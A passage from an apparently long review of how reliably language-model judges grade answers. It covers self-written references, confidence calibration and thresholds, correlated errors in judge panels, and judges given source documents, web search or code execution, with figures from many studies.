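| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 33% | 20 points | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 35% | 11 points | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89% | 35% | 22 points | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% | 44% | 16 points | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86% | 55% | 17 points | 0.13 | 0.41 |

A judge that knew nothing could produce the same drop in F1, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that a judge must know the answer. If a judge accepts everything, its F1 is 89% where four in five candidate answers are correct and 33% where one in five is. Candidates usually get the same questions wrong as the judge, so a gap of this kind is likely whatever the judge knows. Lin and colleagues noticed the problem when they also split the verdicts by whether the candidate was right. Judges did well on correct answers and badly on incorrect ones, because they marked too many answers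 as correct. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

So these judges often misgraded answers to questions they could answer correctly. The correlation columns show how closely answering a question correctly goes with grading an answer to it correctly, when the candidate's correctness is held fixed. The correlation was weak without a reference and rose by about 0.35 on average when the judge had its own answer in view. As in the early test of GPT-4 by Zheng and colleagues, seeing its own answer probably stops a judge from repeating the candidate's mistakes.

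A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better grading, though. When verdicts follow the judge's own answer, they improve on the questions it gets right and worsen on the questions it gets wrong, and both changes raise the correlation. On MMLU Pro, the self-written reference beat ordinary judging only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o's own answers also helped it choose between two candidates on questions it had answered correctly and made its choices worse on the rest.

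Suppose a judge answers a share q of the questions correctly and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches its own. If it guesses that the town library opened in 1907, for example, it rejects the correct answer, 1911. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the candidate's, it accepts a share q of the correct answers. It accepts an incorrect answer only if it has made the same mistake, so it accepts a share (1 − q)c of the incorrect ones, where c is the chance that two wrong answers to a question coincide. With c at 0.3, a judge that is right 80% of the time accepts 80% of the correct answers and 6% of the incorrect ones, which is very good grading. A judge that is right 20% of the time accepts 20% of the correct answers and 24% of the incorrect ones, so its approval counts slightly against an answer.

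Answering first also makes the judge rely on recall, which is usually weaker than recognition. In the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues, GPT 5.4 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 by recognising scores. If it graded strictly by its own answers, it would accept only the half of the true scores that it could recall and almost none of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy would fall to about 0.75.

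The judge may also fail to notice that its reference is bad. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user. For one group of incorrect answers, their confidence was close to 0 when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared as their own. A judge may therefore check a self-written reference more critically if the prompt does not present it as the judge's own, as in Lin and colleagues' procedure.

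### How to measure a judge's confidence

A reference the judge writes itself does harm mainly when the judge is guessing. The simplest way for a developer to tell when it is guessing is to have it rate its confidence as a number along with its verdict. Researchers call this number stated confidence.

Token probability comes from inside the model. Before a language model writes anything, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had models say whether an answer was true, and took the highest score among the spellings of "True" (s_T) and the highest among the spellings of "False" (s_F). The confidence is then

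P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_F − s_T))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "True" gives 0.88. For a judge without a reference, this number measures only how plausible the judge finds the claim. The judge can therefore be confident without having checked the claim, because it finds the claim very plausible or very implausible.

A developer without access to the scores can estimate the judge's confidence from agreement across samples. The judge grades the same answer several times with some randomness, and its confidence is the share of samples that give the most common verdict. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, combined this idea with token probability. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities.

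The table compares these methods for GPT-4 Turbo choosing between chatbot replies, using people's preferences as the standard. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a judge that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

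| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Five prompts, example preferences assigned at random | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, real annotators' preferences | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Random preferences worked nearly as well as real ones, so most of the improvement must come from varying the prompt and averaging the results, and only a little from imitating particular people.

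### Thresholds, escalation and guarantees

If each verdict comes with a confidence, a developer can set a threshold and accept only the verdicts above it. The remaining answers go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and any that model is unsure about can go to a person. A judge with a search tool could also look the claim up first. Coverage is the share of answers that some judge grades with confidence above its threshold.

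Requiring 90% confidence from a judge does not guarantee 90% agreement with people. When Jung and colleagues tried this threshold with GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, the judge gave verdicts on 89.6% of the pairs but reached 90% agreement in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data, because it was overconfident.

Their own method sets the threshold on a few hundred answers that people have already marked. Suppose the developer tolerates 10% disagreement and has 500 marked answers. The judge is at least 90% confident on 200 of them and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. Since 12 might be a lucky count, the method works out how high the true rate could be before a count of 12 or fewer became less than 10% likely. The limit is about 8.8%, which meets the target. If the threshold drops to 0.8, the judge covers 300 answers and disagrees on 25. That is 8.3%, but the limit is now about 10.8%, so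 the developer stays at 0.9 and accepts a coverage of 40%. In symbols, the method promises that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ is the threshold, α is the disagreement that the developer tolerates, and δ is the risk of an unlucky set of marked answers. Both α and δ are 0.1 in the example.

The method worked as promised on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the target was 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone agreed with them about 78% of the time. A chain of judges started with Mistral 7B, passed doubtful cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4, and left cases that were still in doubt ungraded. It met the target in 91% of the splits, grading 63.2% of the pairs and using GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those.

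The method guarantees only that the judge will usually agree with the people who marked the calibration answers. That agreement is close to truth if they looked each claim up, but they may have just chosen whichever answer sounded better. The guarantee is also an average, so a judge could meet it by being right on common topics and wrong on most of the obscure ones. It also assumes that new answers resemble the marked ones. Jung and colleagues found that it still held for answers from models absent from the marked set, but it may not hold when the subject changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats the transfer of calibration between domains as a distinct failure mode.

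### Ignorance and false belief

A confidence threshold can catch answers that a judge grades with low confidence, but it misses those the judge grades wrongly with high confidence. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers about three kinds of facts.

| What the judge has learned | Answers | Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true fact | 700 | High | 686 | 14 |
| Nothing | 200 | Low | 100 | 100 |
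| A false version of the fact | 100 | High | 10 | 90 |

If every verdict counts, the error rate is 20.4%. A threshold that sends the 200 low-confidence answers to a person leaves 800 verdicts (80% coverage), of which 104, or 13%, are wrong. A stricter threshold doesn't lower the error rate further, because the judge is as sure of its false beliefs as of its true ones. If the threshold removes half of the 700 answers that rest on true beliefs and half of the 100 that rest on false ones, coverage falls to 40% and the error rate is still 13%. No threshold would therefore satisfy a developer who insists on at most 10% error. To meet that guarantee, the judge would have to abstain on every answer, and calibration would show this only if the people who marked the calibration answers did not hold the same false beliefs.

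Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well a model's confidence exposes errors that it makes consistently. They compared wrong answers that a model repeated, with the same meaning, in all of 15 further samples with wrong answers that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a measure based on agreement across samples separated right answers from the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated errors was 0.52, about the same as guessing. The AUROC also fell from 0.85 to 0.62 for the answer's token probability and from 0.80 to 0.68 for P(True). Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so a greater share of their errors were the kind that confidence reveals poorly.

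Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving everything else about the models unchanged. On all five benchmarks and for both models, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 38% to 51% on a set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the overall harm to majority voting over samples was small. In one model, higher token probability indicated correct answers with reasoning off but errors with reasoning on.

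These two studies measured how models answer questions, not how they grade answers. A judge that would give the same wrong answer fifteen times will presumably also mark that answer correct, with little uncertainty, when a candidate gives it.

Outside these hard cases, models' confidence usually rises with their accuracy but is too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. In *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), models answered factual questions about software development, and their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, though every model was overconfident. Yeom and colleagues found average calibration errors between 0.27 and 0.37 when ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters assessed their own answers on three benchmarks, including TriviaQA. With errors that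 large, a model that states 90% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time.

Such figures depend on how the answers are graded. Yeom and colleagues first used another language model to grade their multiple-choice answers. In a sample that people also checked, the model marked 66.0% of answers correct, while the people marked only 37.9% correct, so the researchers switched to matching the option letters. If they had kept the lenient judge, the overconfident models would have looked much better calibrated.

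In at least one case, a judge tended to be more confident about factuality when it was wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a typed decision model, on long answers to questions from an internet forum. Over all criteria, Jev's confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70. On factuality alone, the AUROC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and Jev got 59.3% of the 118 verdicts wrong. The human labels may partly explain these results, since whether ChatGPT or a forum user wrote an answer predicted the labels about as well as the judges did.

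### What a vote can add

If a judge cannot detect its own false beliefs, perhaps other judges can. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Other patterns of error give quite different results, even with each judge's accuracy still at 70%.

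| Where the judges' errors fall | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same answer | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| Always all three on the same answer | 70% |
| Always exactly two on the same answer | 55% |

The last row comes from counting errors. Three judges make 90 errors over 100 answers. If every answer that any judge gets wrong is one that exactly two judges get wrong, the errors fall on 45 answers, and the majority is wrong on each of them.

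Voting therefore removes mistakes that only one judge makes, such as a slip in arithmetic or one model's dislike of a certain style, but it also removes knowledge that only one judge has. Suppose one judge knows that the library opened in 1911 and two others guess with even odds of being right. The majority is wrong whenever both guesses are wrong, so the panel is right 75% of the time, while the judge that knows the date would always be right. If the two guessers abstained, the third judge would decide and the panel would always be right too, so it is useful to combine abstention with voting as long as the guessers have low confidence.

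A vote can also discard a warning before anyone has checked it. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, one of the five judges grading an AI dental hygiene coach flagged content as invented that the other four did not. No expert has graded those responses, so the lone judge may have been right, but a majority vote would have discarded its flags either way.

### How often judges share errors

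Researchers summarise the dependence within a panel as the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human readers determined the correct label. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than about 2.6 independent judges.

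The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which human readers disagreed most, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, the simulation accounted for item difficulty, which explained less than a tenth of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

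Newer judges are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with a panel of five small open models, and with a mixed panel of eleven that combined these eight with three Gemini models. Each model chose between the two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench (a benchmark for judges) and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF (a set of safety preferences).

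| Panel | RewardBench, average judge | Independent judges it is worth | Majority | SafeRLHF, average judge | Independent judges it is worth | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% | 65% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% | 71% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% | 67% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

If three judges were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, because they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On SafeRLHF, their vote was less accurate than the three judges were on average. Choosing models from different companies did not help, since on RewardBench their errors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of the three Gemini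 models (0.40). Adding weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but whether that was worth the loss in average accuracy depended on the dataset.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often other judges repeat one judge's mistakes. They used HealthBench, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. Jev gave 92 wrong verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then graded the same items. They repeated Jev's error in 55.8% of their verdicts. If the judges' errors were independent, the rate would have been an estimated 27.5%, based on how often each judge gives the same wrong verdict on comparable items.

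The judges' errors overlapped most where Jev was most certain. On 12 of its most confident errors, the three judges repeated 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. Disagreement among the physicians does not explain this overlap, since they had been unanimous on 11 of the 12. The overlap undermines escalation as well as voting, because verdicts this confident are never escalated, and the next judge would mostly have confirmed them. Across nine sets of items, passing Jev's doubtful verdicts to one of these three judges never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test items. However, it often matched the best language model judge for less than half the cost. A majority vote of the three was no more accurate on HealthBench than Gemini alone.

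More complex ways of counting votes help little. Kohli weighted judges by their accuracy. Even with the correct labels available to set the weights, the best method closed only 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Althoubi weighted a single model's repeated answers by its confidence and tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None reliably beat a plain majority vote. As Feng and colleagues point out, averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share.

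Models' errors overlap much less when they write answers than when they give verdicts. Tan, Sun and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B kept repeating one wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same answer on only 9.6% of them. The models differ from those on HealthBench, but the format probably matters too. A written answer can be wrong in many ways, but when the only verdicts are correct and incorrect, two judges that misgrade the same answer must give the same verdict. A developer may therefore learn more from a panel if each judge writes its own answer before it sees the candidate's. For example, three judges might all accept 1907 as the library's opening date, but if they had first written 1907, 1894 and 1923, the developer would know that the panel doesn't know the date.

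## Giving the judge sources, web search and code

A judge that answers the question first, abstains or votes with other judges still relies only on what models learned in training. A judge that also has a page from the town archive showing that the library opened in 1911 can reject the claim that it opened in 1907. A search engine can find such a page, and a program can check a calculation the judge might get wrong.

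When the judge is given source material, it grades groundedness, meaning whether the material supports the claim. Groundedness matches truth only if the material is correct and covers the claim. If the archive page wrongly gives 1907, the judge will accept that date.

### The same judge with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 preprint by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, compares how judges grade the same answers with and without the source. The model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

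One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people recorded whether a document supports each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. The choice of judge made much less difference, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini Flash.

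The low scores without the document are partly due to the design of the test. The labels record whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and a judge that hasn't seen the document can't know what it leaves out. A claim that the judge knows to be true may therefore be labeled "unsupported". Even with the document, the judges got about one claim in five wrong.

RAGTruth, a collection of answers from systems that retrieve passages and write replies based on them, includes a question about the usual cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages but replied that they did not give enough information to estimate the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The reply is fluent and avoids guessing, so it looks careful. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one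 gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $500.

Judges without the source also flagged much of the correct text. In RAGTruth answers with no errors, they flagged 73 to 80% of the text, compared with 25 to 57% when they had the passages. On news summaries from the FRANK dataset, Gemini flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769 with the article, entirely because it flagged fewer correct sentences. In other studies, judges without a reference were usually too generous. The judges here may have been too harsh because the prompt listed kinds of error to look for.

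It is less certain that the source helps a judge find more errors. In 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, when a small language model decided which complaints matched which errors, the judge found 366 errors without the source passages and 514 with them. The difference disappears if a complaint must quote the marked text to count, because the judge without the passages quoted so much text that its quotes covered almost every error.

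Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met the criterion they had set. The result went in the predicted direction for 50, in the opposite direction for 18 and in neither for 13. They kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so nobody else can confirm when they wrote them. The LLM-AggreFact result depends only on that dataset's labels, so it is among the more secure results in the preprint.

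A larger judge can be worse at using a source. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave several judges the same fixed evidence for 300 claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters graded 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family graded 156 correctly. The larger judge answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. A judge's accuracy with evidence also depends on how much support it requires before committing to a verdict.

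### Which documents help

A judge may treat a document as useful even when it is about the wrong subject, such as another town's library. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the passages for a question with passages of the same length from another question. The judge made 12.4 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with no passages, 7.5 with the right ones and 20.9 with the wrong ones. The share of real errors it found rose from 61% with no passages to 92% with the right ones. It also rose to 76% with the wrong ones, apparently because the judge complained about so much text that some of its complaints happened to be right. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right passages lowered that share by only two to five points.

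For questions with one correct answer, a reference answer helped the judge more than a source did. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from the HaluEval dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with background knowledge that contained the answer, and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the last figure comes from how the test works, since a correct candidate answer repeats the reference and the judge rarely rejects it. The reference had only a small advantage on the invented answers, of which the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the background knowledge.

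On news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary made it less accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article alone and 0.618 with both the article and the reference. With the reference alone, it scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it reached with neither. Adding the reference to the article also raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%, probably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference, which is shorter than the article and easier to compare with the candidate summary.

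*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar preference for convenient evidence in newer judges, including GPT-5.5. The judges had to tell whether documents were still current, using the documents themselves and an incomplete record. They tended to rely on the record, so they missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. When the prompt warned them that the record might be incomplete, they caught most of these problems again, but they also raised as many false alarms as they had without the record. The warning seems to have made them switch from one source to the other instead of weighing the two.

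Even the question can mislead a judge that has no source. On the HaluEval questions, Gemini wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and use it as a reference, without being asked to. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

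When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three sentences of a source closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source but made slightly more unfounded complaints. Numbering the sentences in the full source and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced unfounded complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before. Having the judge restate the source before grading made its verdicts worse, even though the restatements were mostly accurate.

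### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and one document or search will rarely cover them all. Researchers therefore split the answer into claims and check each one separately. Suppose a candidate model writes: "The library opened in 1907 with money from a mill owner. It moved to Station Road in 1954."

The judge first separates the three claims. It then replaces words such as "it" in each claim with the name of the library and the town, because a search for "it moved in 1954" would return nothing useful. Next it writes one or more search queries for each claim, reads the results and gives a verdict.

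| Self-contained claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town's public library opened in 1907 | An archive page that gives 1911 | Contradicted |
| A mill owner paid for the town's public library | An old newspaper report that names him | Supported |
| The town's public library moved to Station Road in 1954 | Nothing about a move | Undecided |

Finally, the judge has to combine the verdicts. A strict rule fails the whole answer if any claim fails. This suits short answers, but small errors in checking add up when an answer is long. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, then an answer with n true claims passes with probability

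P(pass) = 0.95ⁿ

For 20 claims this is about 36%, so the strict rule would fail almost two-thirds of answers that contain no errors. If the judge instead reports the share of claims it accepts, the same answers score 95% on average. But that score counts every claim equally, so a serious error lowers it no more than a trivial one. It also depends on how finely the judge splits the answer into claims.

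FActScore introduced a version of this method in 2023, checking each claim against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question, so that a model can't raise its score with true but irrelevant facts. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes did better than human annotators, but the annotators were not experts, and people who check many facts in a long text get tired and run out of time. The comparison therefore shows that SAFE could replace ordinary paid annotation for some purposes, but not that it matches a specialist with time to look things up.

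### Searching in several rounds

A short answer usually contains only one claim, so there is little to split, but the first search may still miss the evidence. In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a judge that searches three times. In each round, the judge writes a query, receives up to three search results and summarises them. It then notes whether the summary supports or contradicts the candidate answer and what is still missing, and uses these notes to write the next query. After the third round, it reads all the queries, summaries and notes, then marks the answer correct or incorrect.

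The model writes its first query from the question alone, without using the answer it is grading. This is a sensible precaution, because if the answer wrongly says that a library opened in 1907, a search for "library opened 1907" is more likely to return pages that repeat the mistake.

Badshah and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro as both candidates and judges, with 300 questions from each of five datasets. On two of the datasets, HotpotQA and AmbigQA (whose questions can have more than one reading), three graduate researchers also marked the answers. The table shows Cohen's kappa between their majority vote and GPT-4o mini's verdicts.

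| Candidate model | AmbigQA, no search | AmbigQA, SAGE | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Without search, the judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In one case, judges without search accepted a candidate's answer that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television series *Half & Half*. SAGE rejected the answer after finding sources that named Melonie Daniels.

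Search helped most where the judge's own knowledge was out of date. On the changing facts in FreshQA, search raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy in grading GPT-3.5's answers from 70% to 91%. On the older trivia questions in TriviaQA, it raised accuracy only from 85% to 89%. Gemini graded two of the three candidates there slightly less accurately with search. Accuracy on both datasets was measured against the verdicts of a GPT-4 judge with a reference answer, so the figures also include that judge's mistakes.

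Badshah and colleagues added the parts of SAGE one at a time, with GPT-4o mini as both candidate and judge.

| Set-up | Kappa on AmbigQA | Kappa on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search with the original question | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |

One plain search gave about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and more than half on HotpotQA. The later rounds add both evidence and reasoning, and the table doesn't separate their effects. A fourth round made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant text had accumulated. Results also depended on the search service. On AmbigQA, three rounds gave a kappa of 0.91 with Serper, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily.

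These datasets have been public for years, so a search may sometimes return a page that contains the benchmark's own answer. The judge would then have a reference answer, which it would not have for a new question about a small town. A judge can also find accurate evidence and reason wrongly from it. This was the largest group, 32 cases, in a sample of 100 where SAGE disagreed with the human markers.

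### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Searching is unnecessary when the judge can grade an answer correctly from memory. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues have the judge try this first, and they accept its verdict if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the judge receives three search results and grades again, abstaining if its confidence is below a second threshold. They set both thresholds using answers with known labels, much as Jung and colleagues did, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

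With the limit at 20%, search greatly increased the share of answers that a judge could grade. The table shows this share for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B's answers, memory only | Qwen3-8B's answers, search when unsure | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, memory only | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, search when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 14% | 81% | 12% | 51% |
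| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 15% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 86% | 24% | 53% |

The stronger candidate's answers were harder to grade, even with search. A 20% limit is also generous, since it allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong. With a 5% limit, none of the four judges could grade more than 21% of the answers on any dataset, with or without search. All four were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), and larger judges may do better.

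Searching made a judge less sure for 14% to 29% of the answers, and the second threshold then often led the judge to abstain. About three months later, the same queries returned largely different pages, but the error rate stayed within the limit with the old thresholds.

This method avoids the most searches on questions the judge can answer from memory. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers without searching, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-4B accepted only 9%. But a judge that is confident in a wrong answer never runs the search. If it is confident that the library opened in 1907, it will reject 1911, even though a single query would have found the archive page. Searching for every answer takes more queries, but it gives the judge a chance to correct such mistakes.

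### How much of the gain needs search

A judge with search usually works through the answer in smaller steps and makes more model calls than a judge without it, and it often gets a better prompt. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful comparison because it tests both a simple and a detailed prompt without tools.

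Their system chooses the better of two answers. A model first decides which of three tools suit the answers: fact-checking by web search, code execution or a mathematics checker. The system then runs the chosen tools on each answer, and a final model call uses the results to pick the better one. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The fact-checking tool follows SAFE's steps but skips the relevance check, because in pairwise grading a false claim counts against an answer even if the claim has little to do with the question.

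Findeis and colleagues built a test for long factual answers by having GPT-4o mini write two answers to each prompt and then inserting factual errors into one of them by hand. The table shows how often the judges chose the answer without the inserted errors.

| Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

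With the simple prompt, tools appear to add 18 points, but switching to the detailed prompt adds 15 with the same model and no search. The detailed prompt, taken from an evaluation system called Arena-Hard, tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. GPT-4o could therefore detect many of the inserted errors without search, but the simple prompt did not lead it to do so. Anyone who tested only the simple prompt would wrongly attribute most of the 18-point gain to search.

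The experiment never combined search with the Arena-Hard prompt, so the two-point difference does not show how much search would add to a well-prompted judge. The two figures in the right-hand column come from almost the same system, because the ordinary judge, with its simple or detailed prompt, decides only when no tool seems useful. That happened for at most 2.2% of the pairs in the three main tests. In the other cases, the final decision does not use the Arena-Hard prompt. A judge with both that prompt and search might do better than 81%.

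The result also depends on the facts in the test. GPT-4o mini generated the answers largely from its own training, and a stronger model from the same company was probably trained on many of the same facts. No prompt can help a judge recall a fact that was missing from its training data, such as the opening date of an obscure library. For such questions, almost all of the gain would have to come from search, as the results on FreshQA suggest.

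Findeis and colleagues also had three people annotate the pairs. The annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie, and when they chose a winner, they picked the answer without inserted errors 76.8% of the time. The tool-using judge did better than the annotators, but so did GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools.

### Running code

A judge that only reads code may miss evidence of whether it works. Findeis and colleagues let their judge run code with OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write extra tests, run them and draw a conclusion. For each of 310 difficult programming problems from a collection called APPS, they paired a correct solution from the collection with a failed attempt by GPT-4.

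Code execution raised a GPT-3.5 Turbo judge's accuracy at choosing the correct program from 31% to 71%, and that of GPT-4o with the detailed prompt from 38% to 72%. These are the largest gains in the study, but both judges started far below the 50% expected from chance. Without tools, the judges preferred the failed programs, perhaps because GPT-4 had written them in a style that the judges favour. If so, part of the gain comes from stopping the judges from following style. The worst judge without tools was right only 26% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 74% accuracy without running any code. Even with code execution, both judges chose the failed program in more than a quarter of the pairs, although they could run both programs.

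Code execution made the judge worse on easy programming problems. Without tools, the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time on the HumanEval benchmark, and adding tools lowered accuracy by as much as nine points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code introduced noise. A test that the model writes itself can be wrong, just like a self-written reference, and may lead the judge to change a verdict it had got right by reading the code.

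The results in mathematics were mixed. To make a hard test, Findeis and colleagues kept 116 word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired its wrong answers with the correct ones. The judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat them all. On RewardMATH, another set of mathematics problems, the judge with tools did better than GPT-4o with the detailed prompt alone. Running a calculation does not help much if the judge has misunderstood the problem, because the program will then calculate the wrong thing.

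Tools also improved accuracy on simple mathematics and on short factual answers from TruthfulQA. On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, accuracy fell by less than two points, because the system used the ordinary judge in 73.9% of these cases. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's mistakes and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. In several of those nine, it checked the facts in both answers when the better answer was a refusal to help with something dangerous. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

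### Lookups by newer judges

Most of the judges in these search experiments are now old, and newer models can recall more facts. Whether lookups still help them depends a good deal on how they use the results. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether judges could tell genuine references to scientific papers from fabricated or altered ones. The false references included invented titles and real papers with the wrong authors attached.

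The table shows how GPT-5.1 did with and without lookups on the main development set of 1,119 citations. The program in the last two rows is a rule-based checker that Kim and colleagues wrote.

| Set-up | Bad citations caught | Genuine citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
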